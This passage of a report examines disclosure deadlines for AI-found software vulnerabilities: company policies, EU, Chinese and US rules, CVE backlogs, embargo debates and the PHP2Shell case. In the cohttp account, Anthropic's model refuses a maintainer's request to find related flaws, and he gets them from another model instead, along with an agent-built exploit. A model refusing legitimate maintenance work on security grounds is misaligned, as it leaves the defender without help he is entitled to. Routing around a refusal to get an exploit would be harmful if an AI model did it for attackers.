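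Unlike Project Zero, Anthropic still gives extra time after a patch. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a patch (formerly 45) before publishing full technical details. If a maintainer patches a serious flaw on day 25, the wait lasts until day 55, but if there is no patch, Anthropic publishes the flaw on day 30. Another sentence in the policy makes this unclear, because it commits Anthropic to sharing details at the deadline or when a patch comes out, "whichever comes first". In June, VulnCheck cited that sentence as half of an apparent contradiction. Anthropic may mean that it will publish a short notice first and the full details later, but the policy does not state this.

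A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. Anthropic will agree on a longer schedule with the vendor for flaws in a shared specification, or in critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update. If nobody answers a report within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator, and it still publishes when the time runs out.

When Anthropic and a maintainer disagree about severity, the maintainer's view usually prevails, so rating a serious flaw as medium gives the maintainer 15 more days. Project Zero avoids this problem by ignoring severity. Silvanovich argues that although less severe flaws do less harm, attackers are no less likely to find them. That is true, but ignoring severity suits a team that reports only substantial flaws. Anthropic sends thousands of reports of every severity, many to volunteers, and a flat 30-day deadline would put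 as much pressure on them to fix trivial bugs as dangerous ones.

Of the three, only Anthropic has a written limit on how fast it reports flaws. Before sending a large batch to one project, it tries to agree on a rate that the maintainers can sustain. The limit does not apply to flaws already under attack.

Under Anthropic's policy, a human security researcher has generally confirmed every finding before the company reports it. But by November, nearly two-thirds of its reports had gone straight to maintainers without the outside firms' check. The new deadlines do not cover findings that no human has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner. Zorz (2026) points out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that Anthropic has not said which deadline applies to those findings. Anthropic's dashboard does not show how many of the direct reports its own staff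 had checked, so outsiders cannot tell what share of its reports the 30-day limit will cover.

Anthropic also has not always kept to its deadlines. In June VulnCheck counted ten findings that had passed the 90-day limit without publication, with 168 more due to reach it within a month. In November Anthropic acknowledged that it was still holding overdue high- and critical-severity reports, without saying how many, and gave the maintainers another 30 days. That grace period had not run out by early December. Given the state of the maintainers' queues, the leniency was probably better for users. But a deadline only hurries maintainers who believe it will be enforced, and Project Zero's deadline is more credible because it has a record of publishing on time.

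### OpenAI's open-ended policy

In its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI says, "We do not commit to strict publication timelines." It usually publishes a flaw only when the vendor or maintainer agrees, but it reserves the right to publish without consent in several situations, including when attackers are using the flaw, when it cannot reach anyone, and when the recipient has not acted with reasonable care. It may also report the flaw to CISA or a national computer emergency response team instead of publishing it.

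Under OpenAI's disclosure policy, a security engineer reviews every finding from an automated system before the company reports it. OpenAI also checks whether it uses the affected software and, if it does, alerts its own teams. This is sensible, but it lets OpenAI start responding before other users. The policy sets no limit on the pace of reports, and it lists "high scale, low friction" among its principles.

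OpenAI gave its reasons in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025). It expected models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which maintainers would need longer to fix well. Google and Anthropic expected the same increase but decided to allow less time because they were thinking about attackers. OpenAI also wrote its policy before the surge of 2026. In October, after coordinating the disclosure of flaws in the programming language PHP, it published a five-stage response plan for critical flaws, but it has not announced a deadline.

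| | Google Project Zero, since 13 November 2026 | Anthropic, for reports from 1 January 2027 | OpenAI, since September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 90 days, then 60 from February 2027 and 30 from January 2028 | 30 days for high and critical flaws, 45 for others | None |
| Extra time after a patch | None | 30 days before full details | No set period |
| If attackers are using the flaw | 7 days | 7 days, with up to 7 more on request | May publish without consent |
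| Human check before a report | No explicit rule, but a high standard for reproducing flaws | A security researcher, with exceptions | A security engineer |
| If nobody answers | Publishes on the deadline | Outside coordinator after 15 days, then publishes on the deadline | May publish or tell a government body |
| Limit on pace | None stated | Seeks agreement before a large batch | None stated |

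### Committing to a secret finding

While a flaw is secret, outsiders have to trust the company that claims to have found it. Anthropic tries to reduce that need for trust by publishing a cryptographic hash for each finding in a public ledger.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. Anthropic uses SHA-3-512, which produces 512 bits, or 128 hexadecimal digits. Anyone with the file can quickly recompute the string. Changing a single letter of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string or to construct a second file that matches it. A finder can therefore commit to a finding as follows.

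1. The finder writes a description of the flaw, *m*, and computes its hash, *h* = H(*m*).
2. The finder publishes *h* and keeps *m* secret.
3. Once users are safe, the finder publishes *m*.
4. Anyone can compute H(*m*) and compare it with the *h* published earlier.

If the description *m* were one of a million possible sentences, an attacker could hash them all and see which one matched the published hash. Careful finders therefore add a long random string *r*, publish the hash of *r* and *m* together, and reveal both at the end.

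A match proves that the finder had exactly this text by the time the hash appeared. It does not prove that the flaw is real or serious, that a model found it, or that nobody else found it first. To show that a flaw exists while keeping it secret, a finder would need something stronger, such as a zero-knowledge proof, which can prove a claim without revealing the details behind it.

Anthropic's ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November, more than the company's 5,087 reports, because it also includes findings the company plans to report. A new entry has only a hash and a date. Anthropic adds the severity and the date of discovery after it sends the report, and the project and type of flaw when the disclosure window closes. Withdrawn entries are marked and stay on the list, so the company cannot remove its mistakes unnoticed.

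The dates in Anthropic's ledger are weak evidence because they come from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash. Outsiders can rely only on the date when someone independent saved a copy of the ledger. Until Anthropic publishes the text behind a hash, the hash shows only that the company hashed something. As of June, Anthropic had revealed the details of 27 of the 1,611 entries, according to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*. The think tank wants AI companies to publish combined figures in the meantime on the types of flaw, the cost of finding them and how maintainers respond. These figures would be more useful to most readers than a list of hashes and need not break any embargo.

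### What the European Union requires

AI companies can change their policies at any time. Manufacturers who sell in the European Union have been legally required to report some flaws since 11 September 2026, when the reporting rules of the Cyber Resilience Act took effect (European Commission, *Safer and more secure digital products*, 2026). The Act sets security requirements for hardware and software, and most of its other rules start in December 2027.

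The duty covers severe security incidents and "actively exploited" vulnerabilities. Brombach (2026), in *CRA Reporting*, quotes the legal definition of the latter, which requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw in a system without its owner's permission. The manufacturer files one report on an online platform. It goes to the manufacturer's national CSIRT (computer security incident response team) and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists the steps:

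- an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using the flaw;
- a fuller notification, with a first assessment, within 72 hours of the same moment;
- a final report within 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure is available.

The national team then passes the report to its counterparts in other countries where the product is on sale.

The Act also sets lighter rules for open-source software stewards, which are organisations, typically foundations, that give sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use. A steward has to report only to the extent that it takes part in developing the software, and regulators cannot fine it.

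If Anthropic reports a flaw to a manufacturer and no attacker has used it, these EU rules do not require the manufacturer to report it to the authorities. The EU will therefore hear about very few of the thousands of flaws that AI companies are finding.

### What China requires

China's Provisions on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities took effect on 1 September 2021. They require companies that provide network products in China to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it, whether or not anyone has exploited it.

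The Provisions also bar finders in China from giving unpublished details of a flaw to anyone abroad except the provider, and normally from publishing a flaw before the provider has a patch. Reporting to the ministry is voluntary for finders, at least on paper. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud told the Apache Software Foundation about Log4Shell, a critical flaw in one of its open-source libraries. According to Chinese press reports that December, the ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months because the company had not told the ministry promptly.

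### What the United States offers

On 14 July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a US government clearinghouse that would gather findings from government and industry, rank them and coordinate repairs. CISA, the Treasury and the Department of Defense take part. The programme does not require anyone to report findings, and according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), it does not order companies to make fixes. At launch the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data.

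*CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) describes a Gold Eagle tool that CISA and the Treasury launched in August to spot duplicate reports and help validate the rest. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said that the government had promised too much but that the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. Filtering out duplicates would be useful because maintainers spend so much time on them, but people would still need to write and accept the fixes.

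### A store of unfixed flaws

In October 2023, dozens of security specialists signed an open letter to EU officials opposing a rule in the draft Cyber Resilience Act that required flaws to be reported within 24 hours. They warned that the rule would give many government agencies a live database of flaws with no fix. Intelligence services could use these flaws for surveillance, they said, and criminals or foreign states could steal the database. They asked the EU to require reports only once a fix was available and to ban agencies from using the reports offensively.

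The evidence for this worry comes from China. In *Sleight of Hand* (2023), Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how reports to the ministry can reach bodies linked to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* for 2022 linked a rise in Chinese state hackers' use of previously unknown flaws to the rule's first full year. Microsoft could see the rise but not where the hackers got the flaws, so its explanation is plausible but unproven.

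Supporters of the EU rule reply that it covers only flaws that some attacker already has, so reporting them mainly helps defenders catch up. The final Act also lets a national team delay passing on a report in exceptional cases, such as during coordinated disclosure. These points answer most of the objection to the EU rule, although a flaw that one spy agency uses against a handful of people becomes more dangerous if twenty more agencies learn of it. They don't answer the objection to China's rule, which covers flaws that no attacker has found.

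The same objection applies to private collections. By November Anthropic held details of thousands of reported but unpatched flaws, as well as more than 31,000 candidates that no outside firm had reviewed. A thief who broke into Anthropic's records, or into any shared clearinghouse, would get far more unfixed flaws than the EU's platform is likely to hold.

### Projects with no legal owner

In the EU, volunteers who maintain a project without a company or foundation and make no money from it have no duty to report flaws. A company that builds their code into a product must tell the authorities if attackers use a flaw in that product, even though the company cannot change the original project. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will also require a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component to tell whoever maintains it and share the code of any fix it has written.

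China's restrictions on people who find flaws apply regardless of who owns the software. A Chinese researcher may send unpublished details abroad only to the product's provider, and if a project has no owner, it is unclear who that would be. In the United States nobody has to report a flaw, so a project with no owner depends on someone choosing to do so.

All three AI companies' policies apply to every project, since they allow publication even if nobody replies. But Anthropic's longer schedules for hard-to-fix software require a vendor to negotiate with. For an abandoned library with no maintainer, the 30 days would run out and the public would learn of a flaw that nobody was fixing. Anthropic could wait longer, because it reserves the right to adjust its deadlines when a repair is exceptionally complex, but there would be no maintainer to request the extra time.

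### Numbering the flaws

Users need to hear about a flaw once there is a fix, and most of them rely on CVE numbers and the National Vulnerability Database for this. Both were under strain before the AI reports arrived. In April 2025 MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE programme under a US government contract, warned that its funding was about to lapse, and CISA extended the contract at the last moment. A year later NIST stopped trying to add scores and product lists to every record in the database.

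Congress has considered a more stable arrangement for the CVE programme. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, describes a proposed amendment to the annual defence bill that would put the programme inside CISA by law, with a 15-member board and a modernisation plan written jointly with NIST. The amendment would also make adding the missing details part of the programme's formal mission. In *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that officials said rigid rules could make the programme slower to adapt. The programme's funding has been a protected line in the budget since January, so the immediate danger has passed. Europe is also building its own capacity, and ENISA can now appoint numbering authorities.

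In September, CISA ended its weekly round-ups of new vulnerabilities to focus on helping organisations set priorities (Geller, 2026, *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach*). The same month, it moved its reporting system to a new, more automated platform.

Many AI-found flaws have no CVE number. By 2 November maintainers had patched 629 of the flaws Anthropic had found, but Anthropic's findings had received only 230 CVE numbers. Even if each number went to a different patched flaw, 399 of the patched flaws, or 63 percent, had none. Some have a GitHub advisory instead, and Anthropic lets maintainers decide whether to publish one. A company whose security tools look only for CVE numbers would get no warning about the flaws without one, and would install the fixes only if it updated for some other reason.

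## Does keeping a flaw secret until it is fixed still protect anyone?

Google and Anthropic shortened their deadlines because they expect attackers to find the same flaws sooner. For the same reason, some open-source maintainers now doubt that they should keep AI-found flaws secret at all.

The dispute is over how likely attackers are to find a flaw before users have installed the fix. An embargo protects users if that is unlikely, but if attackers will probably find the flaw anyway, the embargo mainly hides it from people who could have helped with the repair.

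### The arithmetic of waiting

Suppose that on every day of an embargo there is the same small chance, *h*, that an attacker finds the flaw independently. The chance that it stays secret for one day is 1 − *h*, and the chance that it stays secret for *T* days is 1 − *h* multiplied by itself *T* times. For small *h* that is almost exactly e^(−*hT*), where e is about 2.718. The chance of independent rediscovery within *T* days is therefore

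1 − e^(−*hT*).

*T* has to run until users have installed the fix, which is later than the day the maintainer releases it.

Nobody knows *h*, the daily rate at which attackers find the flaw, so the two rates here are invented. At 0.1 percent a day, the chance that an attacker finds the flaw within 90 days is 1 − e^(−0.09), or about 9 percent. At 2 percent a day, it is 1 − e^(−1.8), or about 83 percent.

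| Invented daily rate | Within 7 days | Within 30 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 3% | 9% |
| 2% | 13% | 45% | 83% |

Project Zero's planned cut from 90 days to 30 takes two months away from the people writing the fix. The cut nearly halves the risk if the true rate is near 2 percent, but lowers it by about six percentage points if the rate is near 0.1 percent.

A risk of 83 percent is not enough reason to publish at once, because publication gives the flaw to every attacker on the first day. A fairer comparison counts the days on which an attacker knows about the flaw and users are still without the fix. Under an embargo of *T* days, the average is *T* − (1 − e^(−*hT*)) ÷ *h*. For 90 days that is about 4 days at a rate of 0.1 percent and 48 days at 2 percent, so working in public is better for users only if they install the fix within 4 days of publication at the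 lower rate, or 48 days at the higher one. This comparison still favours openness, because it treats one attacker who found the flaw alone as being as dangerous as all the attackers who can read a public report.

### Estimates from before the models

The two best-known estimates of how often someone else independently finds the same flaw both date from 2017, and they differ by a factor of about three. Ablon and Bogart studied a private stockpile of flaws for the research organisation RAND and estimated that others find 5.7 percent of them a year. CyberScoop reported that the share was 0.87 percent after 90 days and 40 percent after 14 years. The average flaw in the stockpile lasted 6.9 years before it became public. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,300 flaws in public records and estimated that two or more parties independently find 15 to 20 percent of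 flaws within a year.

The studies counted different things. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) defined RAND's "collision rate" as the share of flaws that someone else discovers *and discloses* in a given period. If a criminal found one of the stockpiled flaws and kept quiet, that would not count. Herr and his colleagues counted repeat reports of the same bug in software such as Chrome and Android, which many people were searching, often for bounty money. RAND's flaws also came from a group that wanted exploits that would last, and so had little use for flaws that others would soon find. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cautioned that RAND's stockpile was small and perhaps unusual.

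Neither set of figures fits a constant rate of rediscovery. If outsiders had kept finding 5.7 percent of RAND's remaining flaws every year, they would have found about 56 percent after 14 years, but RAND observed 40 percent. Some flaws are evidently much harder to find than others, and these remain after the easy ones have been found. In Android, about 20 percent of flaws had a second finder within 90 days, far more than the 6 percent or so that an even rate would give. Herr and Ablon (2017), in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, warned that the length of the period examined can greatly change the result.

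In 2017 the argument was mostly about whether governments should stockpile flaws. A low rate of rediscovery suggested that a spy agency could keep the flaws it found secret for years at little risk to the public, because few others would find them.

### Several finders at once

By 2026, maintainers of widely used software were reporting that flaws were being rediscovered much faster. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* says that flaws found with AI surface "simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day". Similarly, Torvalds complained about duplicates on the private mailing list, and Robinson estimated that 30 percent of the reports to Akrites repeated others. Chainguard independently found the PHP flaw that became public in October. When Anthropic's scanner sent curl 45 findings, Stenberg thought that other people would probably have reported them separately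 if the project had not signed up, because so many people now have capable models.

In *PHP2Shell* (2026), Moussouris, founder of the disclosure consultancy Luta Security, expects many more disclosures that involve several parties, because AI-assisted finders are all auditing the same basic components. A flaw in such a component concerns every vendor that ships it, and each vendor brought into an embargo is another possible source of a leak.

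Duplicate reports do not measure the risk to users directly, because the people who send them are mostly honest. Jacob Bachmeyer (2026), a contributor to a mailing list about open-source security, wrote in the thread *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that the maintainer gets a duplicate report if the other finder means well, but that otherwise attackers are using the flaw while the maintainer keeps the embargo. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of someone else finding a flaw is 2 percent a day and that one finder in ten is hostile. The chance of a hostile finder is then 0.2 percent a day, and the risk over 90 days is about 16 percent instead of 83. Nobody knows the real proportion of hostile finders.

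Attackers also have to sort real flaws from false ones, but this seems to slow them less than it slows defenders, because a maintainer has to assess every report and an attacker can stop at the first flaw that works. Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for Google's Go programming language, thinks it slows both sides equally.

### The case for giving up secrecy

In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026), Valsorda explains why he used to teach new members of the Go team to treat security reports differently from other feedback. Maintainers may ignore an ordinary bug report, but a security researcher was giving them two scarce things, knowledge of the flaw and silence about it until the fix was out. In exchange, the team owed the researcher a prompt reply and public credit.

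Valsorda argues that the ability to find flaws is no longer scarce, because language models are as good as almost any security researcher and both maintainers and attackers can run them. He says open-weight models might need another one to three months to catch up. In his view, the hard part is now deciding which findings are real, and a stranger's report doesn't help much with that. He finds the conclusion uncomfortable. Days earlier he had argued that curl was going too far when it suspended its reporting channels for a month, but he could no longer argue that answering reports was the best use of a maintainer's time.

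Jeremy Stanley, who works on security for the open-source cloud software OpenStack, had reached a similar point in April. In a message that Bachmeyer quoted in a reply, Stanley was "sorely tempted" to assume that others can easily find anything a language model found, and to "give up trying to pretend there's any point to working it under embargo". Stanley cited the number of reports and the risk that someone would publish early. Maintainers of BIND, Unbound and PowerDNS, three widely used programs that run the internet's address system, seem to agree, according to a list Coopersmith posted to the same thread in May.

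Secrecy also makes more work for maintainers. According to Bressers (2026), in *Dear Open Source Developers*, a volunteer maintainer can't put the fix in the public code, so the project's automatic tests don't run on it, and can't ask the usual reviewers to look at it. The maintainer also has to remember who knows what about each of several flaws at once. Large companies have teams that do nothing else and still make mistakes. Bachmeyer concludes that this extra work can delay a patch, so an embargo can increase the risk it is meant to reduce. He suggests that maintainers drop the embargo and hurry when they receive a duplicate report.

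Bressers expects trouble from openness too, especially from large companies whose auditors object to publicly known, unfixed flaws. He advises volunteers to point to the licence, which provides the software "as is". He calls his predictions speculation and concedes that a critical flaw left in a public bug tracker for months may help attackers.

The Linux kernel project has gone furthest in writing this down. Willy Tarreau, a long-time kernel developer, proposed text to separate security flaws from ordinary bugs. Linus Torvalds wanted a simpler rule, that "a 'security' bug that is found by AI is public". Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, replied that this would help the security team a lot, though he had reservations. Torvalds later wrote that handling such bugs on a private list wastes everyone's time, according to Tom's Hardware.

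Under the current document, anyone who used AI to find a bug must "treat it as public" without publishing a reproducer (the code that triggers the bug). A finder who is unsure whether a bug is a security matter should report it privately, and the security team still wants private reports of urgent flaws that attackers can easily exploit on a correctly configured system. The kernel project has therefore adopted only partial disclosure, publishing descriptions of bugs but withholding reproducers. Withholding a reproducer helps only if attackers find it hard to recreate.

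### The case for keeping it

Red Hat, which packages Linux and other open-source software for businesses, published the most prominent defence of embargoes, Fox's *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (2026). Fox argues that the speed of AI cannot override the need for a process that depends on people and trust. MuyLinux's Spanish article of the same title, *La comunicación responsable en la era del “Vulnpocalypse”* (2026), explains at more length that every step after discovery, from confirming the flaw to advising operators, requires coordination between people who trust one another.

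Red Hat justifies its embargoes with the familiar argument that vendors need time to develop, test and package a fix before attackers learn of the flaw. The company has an interest in this argument because its customers pay it for tested and packaged fixes, but vendors do need the time.

None of this answers the argument about odds. If an attacker already knows about the flaw, trust among defenders doesn't change that. But Red Hat shows that a fix takes a minimum amount of time, because people have to test it, and that users are worse off if that work starts only after publication.

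A participant on the kernel's mailing list, in a message also headed *Documentation*, granted that anyone could in theory find an AI-found bug, but objected that this was always true of bugs in open-source code, which anyone could read. They argued that publishing brings a little-known flaw to a much larger audience. This is a good reply to Torvalds's claim that AI-found flaws are public "by definition", because a flaw that ten people could find is still safer than one that ten thousand are reading about. The argument is weaker against the kernel team's observation that several researchers do report the same flaw on the same day.

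Secrecy still helps small projects most. Holt (2026), who maintains MidnightBSD, a small free operating system, wrote in the same thread as Stanley that although an AI model *could* find a given flaw for somebody else, that doesn't mean anyone is looking. Large, popular projects get scanned widely, but smaller ones may not. The rate *h* differs from project to project, so its value for the Linux kernel is a poor guide to its value for a hobbyist's library.

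Holt asked for a few days of secrecy, not 90. A person with a day job can't patch during working hours, even a fix written by AI needs testing, and the release itself takes him several hours. He also asked anyone who publishes at once to include a possible patch. His argument will weaken as scanning gets cheaper, and Anthropic alone has already scanned more than 1,000 projects. For now, waiting a few days barely burdens the finder, and the risk over those days is small at any plausible rate of rediscovery.

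### When the fix gives the flaw away

An embargo can also fail because the fix reveals the flaw. Open-source projects usually write and review their code in public, so attackers can study a fix, now with AI's help, before users can install it.

In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (August 2026), Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, described a flaw in cohttp, an OCaml library for web servers. Flaws of this common kind can expose files outside the folder a server is meant to share. The finder had used one of Anthropic's models, and the report reached Madhavapeddy privately through the trading firm Jane Street. He asked the same model to look for related problems, but it refused on security grounds. He then used DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, which found several. His AI agent also produced a working exploit against a test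 server on his own machine in under a minute.

After some discussion with the reporter, he proposed the fix publicly on GitHub so more people could check it. Review normally takes a few days, and a release follows within a week or two. About ten minutes after he posted the change, his website was receiving probes for that kind of flaw. He concluded that automated programs were watching public repositories, and released the fix on 22 August.

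This is one case, and the timing does not prove that his change prompted the probes. Automated scanners constantly try common flaws of this type on web servers, so some of the probes may have been unrelated. His own experiment is better evidence. He got an exploit from an agent that had only a rough idea of the flaw, so an attacker could have done the same before any fix appeared. A question on a mailing list or a stray change in a forgotten branch of the code might be enough of a hint.

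Older research suggests that a hint about a flaw helps attackers a great deal. Madhavapeddy cites a 2024 experiment by Fang and colleagues in which a GPT-4 agent exploited 87 percent of 15 known flaws when it had their public descriptions, and 7 percent when it did not. Both numbers would probably be higher with today's models. He also cites Google's figure for the average time between a patch and the first attack, which has fallen from about 63 days in 2018–19 to minus seven, meaning that attacks now begin on average a week before the patch. That average covers only flaws that attackers went on to use, so it doesn't measure how many embargoed flaws stayed safe, but it does mean that for the worst ones a patch often comes too late.

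GitHub's backlog in assigning CVE numbers gives attackers still more time to study a published fix. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains rclone, a program for copying files to cloud storage, wrote in a comment that Willison quoted that the project had received about 20 security reports through GitHub in its first ten years and more than 40 in the past month, about three-quarters of which contained something worth looking at. GitHub used to assign a CVE number in two or three days and now takes three to four weeks, so rclone ships its fixes with the number marked as pending, and attackers can read them weeks before it arrives.

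Publishing a fix also prompts people to look for related flaws. Stenberg describes "an army of AI-using researchers" who take each new set of curl fixes and look for similar mistakes, or for cases the fix missed. He hopes open review will find these before a release instead of after it.

Linux had two failures of this sort within about a week in the spring of 2026. The first involved Copy Fail, a kernel flaw that let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine. Kernel developers had already accepted a fix, but the finders published their account, with a working exploit, before many distributors had shipped the fix. The disclosure was badly received because administrators learned of a serious flaw and had nothing to install. Linux's division of labour makes this kind of failure easy. The kernel's security team works only on getting bugs fixed, and reporters are responsible for warning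 distributors through a separate private mailing list. The team advises reporters not to write to that list until the kernel's maintainers have accepted a fix. A reporter who stops at that point has not warned the distributors.

In the other failure, the researcher did follow the usual Linux procedure. He told a closed list of security engineers how serious the flaw was and fixed it in the public code, keeping only the importance of the change secret. Somebody else noticed the change, worked out what it was for and said so publicly. The people involved then declared the embargo over and released the details. Blockchain developers also rely on covert fixes like this, and any method that depends on nobody understanding a public change gets weaker as models get better at reading code.

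### Shorter and fewer secrets

Most of the practical proposals reduce secrecy without ending it. The simplest is a shorter embargo. Once the kernel's security team has a robust fix, it will hold it back for at most 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases, and only to allow for testing and large rollouts. At the invented rate of 2 percent a day, a week's delay carries a 13 percent risk of rediscovery. But the kernel's limit counts from when the fix is ready, so it doesn't shorten the wait if a fix takes two months to write. The distributors' private list counts from the first message, whether or not a fix exists.

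curl ran a short embargo in October. After receiving a report of a serious flaw, the project brought its next release forward by a few weeks. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced on 7 October that a fix for one high-severity flaw, only the third in curl since 2021, would come out on 14 October, and gave no details until then. Users could plan for the update. The announcement also told attackers that curl contained something worth finding, and Madhavapeddy's experience suggests that such notices will get riskier the more they reveal. Project Zero's early notices, which name the product and leave out the type of flaw, run the same risk to a smaller degree.

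Short embargoes suit software such as the kernel, curl or OpenSSL, which reaches users through distributors who can use a week's warning. Security companies can use even less. One of them, Semgrep, learned of a serious flaw less than 24 hours before its planned announcement in November. Its staff added detection and protection to their product and drafted notices to customers. Then other companies published about six hours early, before the vendor had released its patch. Space Rogue, a pseudonymous writer who works for Semgrep, argues in *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn't Security Research. It's Marketing Bullshit* (2026) that an embargo is an agreement among people trying to fix a problem before criminals can exploit it. Over so short a period, rediscovery is a minor worry, and the main threat is a participant who wants to publish first.

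A second proposal is to keep only the most serious flaws secret, as curl has done since 26 October. Stenberg admits that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit minor flaws against curl's users, and says he sees no way to avoid it. Several people warned him that a finder might publicly post a serious flaw, thinking it minor. He thinks this is unlikely because researchers almost never understate what they have found. Their habit of overrating flaws wastes a lot of maintainers' time, but it helps here because it leads them to report doubtful cases privately.

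The rule suits a project with enough outside contributors to use public reports and maintainers who can judge severity quickly. It would suit a small library much less well, because if only one person reads the bug tracker, an open report brings no extra help and still informs attackers. It also suits software in which flaws that look minor really are minor, which is harder to be sure of when an attacker can combine several of them.

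Continuous release shortens the time between a fix and its arrival on users' machines. Madhavapeddy points to Google, which now builds very small, frequent updates into Chrome to prioritize getting fixes to users. That works for a browser, a phone or a cloud service because one company controls both the code and the update. He notes that the maintainers of OCaml and of Docker, a tool for packaging software, don't control the machines that run their software. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) concludes from his article that maintainers should release faster. They can, but somebody else still has to install each release. Frequent releases also leave less time for testing, and users who install a patch that breaks something learn to put off the next one.

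Where patches arrive slowly, users can sometimes protect themselves first by turning off the affected feature or blocking the kind of traffic an attack needs. The kernel's developers ask reporters to include any such measures they find, to protect users until they apply the fix. These measures suit servers with a full-time administrator and large organisations that already filter their traffic, but do little for someone who doesn't know what software their home router contains. Publishing them can also help attackers find the flaw, because attackers can learn which feature to examine from an instruction to switch it off. Semgrep's staff prepared their protective measures in private and planned to release them with the announcement, which is possible only while the embargo holds.

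## What did the PHP disclosure of October 2026 show?

PHP is an open-source programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. On 21 October 2026, its developers released fixes for two critical flaws, known together as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker take over a web server remotely without logging in. The developers had seen the first signs of one of the flaws in 2024, and several groups found it again in August 2026 using AI models. Close to 100 companies prepared for the fix in secret, but information began to leak a day before the release.

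### Two years without a fix

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes the early history. The Foundation is a non-profit that pays some of the language's developers. In 2024 it got funding from Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency for PHP's first outside security audit in years, which the security firm Quarkslab carried out. While fixing one of Quarkslab's findings, a developer under contract to the Foundation noticed signs of a deeper problem. The team thought an attack was possible in theory but found no concrete way to carry one out, and it had other bugs that were clearly harmful.

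The team also could not agree on a repair. The flaw sits in a part of PHP that nearly every request to a website passes through, and every repair had a serious drawback. One broke compatibility with existing code. Another risked giving attackers a new way to knock sites offline, and a third needed changes to so many outside extensions that coordinating them seemed impossible. The team made decisions by consensus and feared making the wrong choice, so work on the fix stopped and restarted for months.

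The Foundation calls the delay a "structural failure" and blames both how the security team makes decisions and its lack of resources. Few developers know that part of PHP well enough to repair it, and they had other duties. A manager in a company would probably have picked the least bad repair and accepted the complaints, but nobody at PHP had that authority. The team has since started moving to majority decisions.

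The flaw had no disclosure deadline. Such deadlines start when an outsider reports a flaw, and PHP's developers had found this one themselves. No outsider knew about it, so none could press them for a fix.

### Ten weeks of secret work

The Foundation got PHP into Patch the Planet, OpenAI's programme of expert help for open-source projects, and the security firm Calif began an audit on 30 July 2026. On 11 August a Calif researcher reported a way to take over servers, which Calif had found with OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack had the same root cause as the problem from 2024. OpenAI reported the same cause that day, and the cloud-security company Wiz reported further ways to attack it on 24 August. According to OpenAI, Wiz discovered both flaws independently.

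Three reports in two weeks are weaker evidence than they seem that others will quickly find whatever a model finds. Calif and OpenAI reported on the same day, but this is less surprising because they were working in the same programme with the same company's models. Wiz's report is better evidence. The Foundation had also scanned PHP with Anthropic's Mythos earlier in the year, yet it credits Calif, OpenAI and Wiz with making the full danger clear, so a strong model does not find every serious flaw the first time it is used on the code.

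From 11 August the fix was the top priority for everyone at the Foundation who worked on security, and they eventually worked through weekends and around the clock. Other reports kept arriving. Between 1 July and mid-October the security team published 15 CVEs and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

The team planned to release the fix on 22 October, 72 days after Calif's report. That would have met a 90-day deadline, but not the shorter ones that Google and Anthropic announced in November. Under Google's 60-day rule, a finder would have published the details on 10 October, and companies were still testing the fixes a week later. Anthropic's 30 days for critical flaws, plus its 14-day extension, would have run out on 24 September, although Anthropic allows more time for software that is hard to update. A shorter deadline might have pushed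 the team to accept a rougher fix sooner, so the case doesn't prove that 60 days is too short. But PHP had paid staff working on little else, and most open-source projects don't.

### How the secret came out

At about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the two CVE numbers began circulating on forums and social media. The posts contained no technical details, and they gave the wrong release time and a severity score of 10.0 instead of 9.2 (Constantin, 2026, *A structural failure*). The PHP team then announced the release publicly and brought it forward by a day, to 14:00 UTC on 21 October. It decided against an immediate release because distributors were still packaging the fix, and many users would have had no easy way to install it.

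In its announcement, the PHP team reserved the right to release even earlier if details became public or if evidence appeared that attackers were using either flaw (Redmond, 2026, *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*). Around 20:00 UTC that evening, Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit working against real targets. Calif deleted it, but copies had already spread. PHP kept to its new date.

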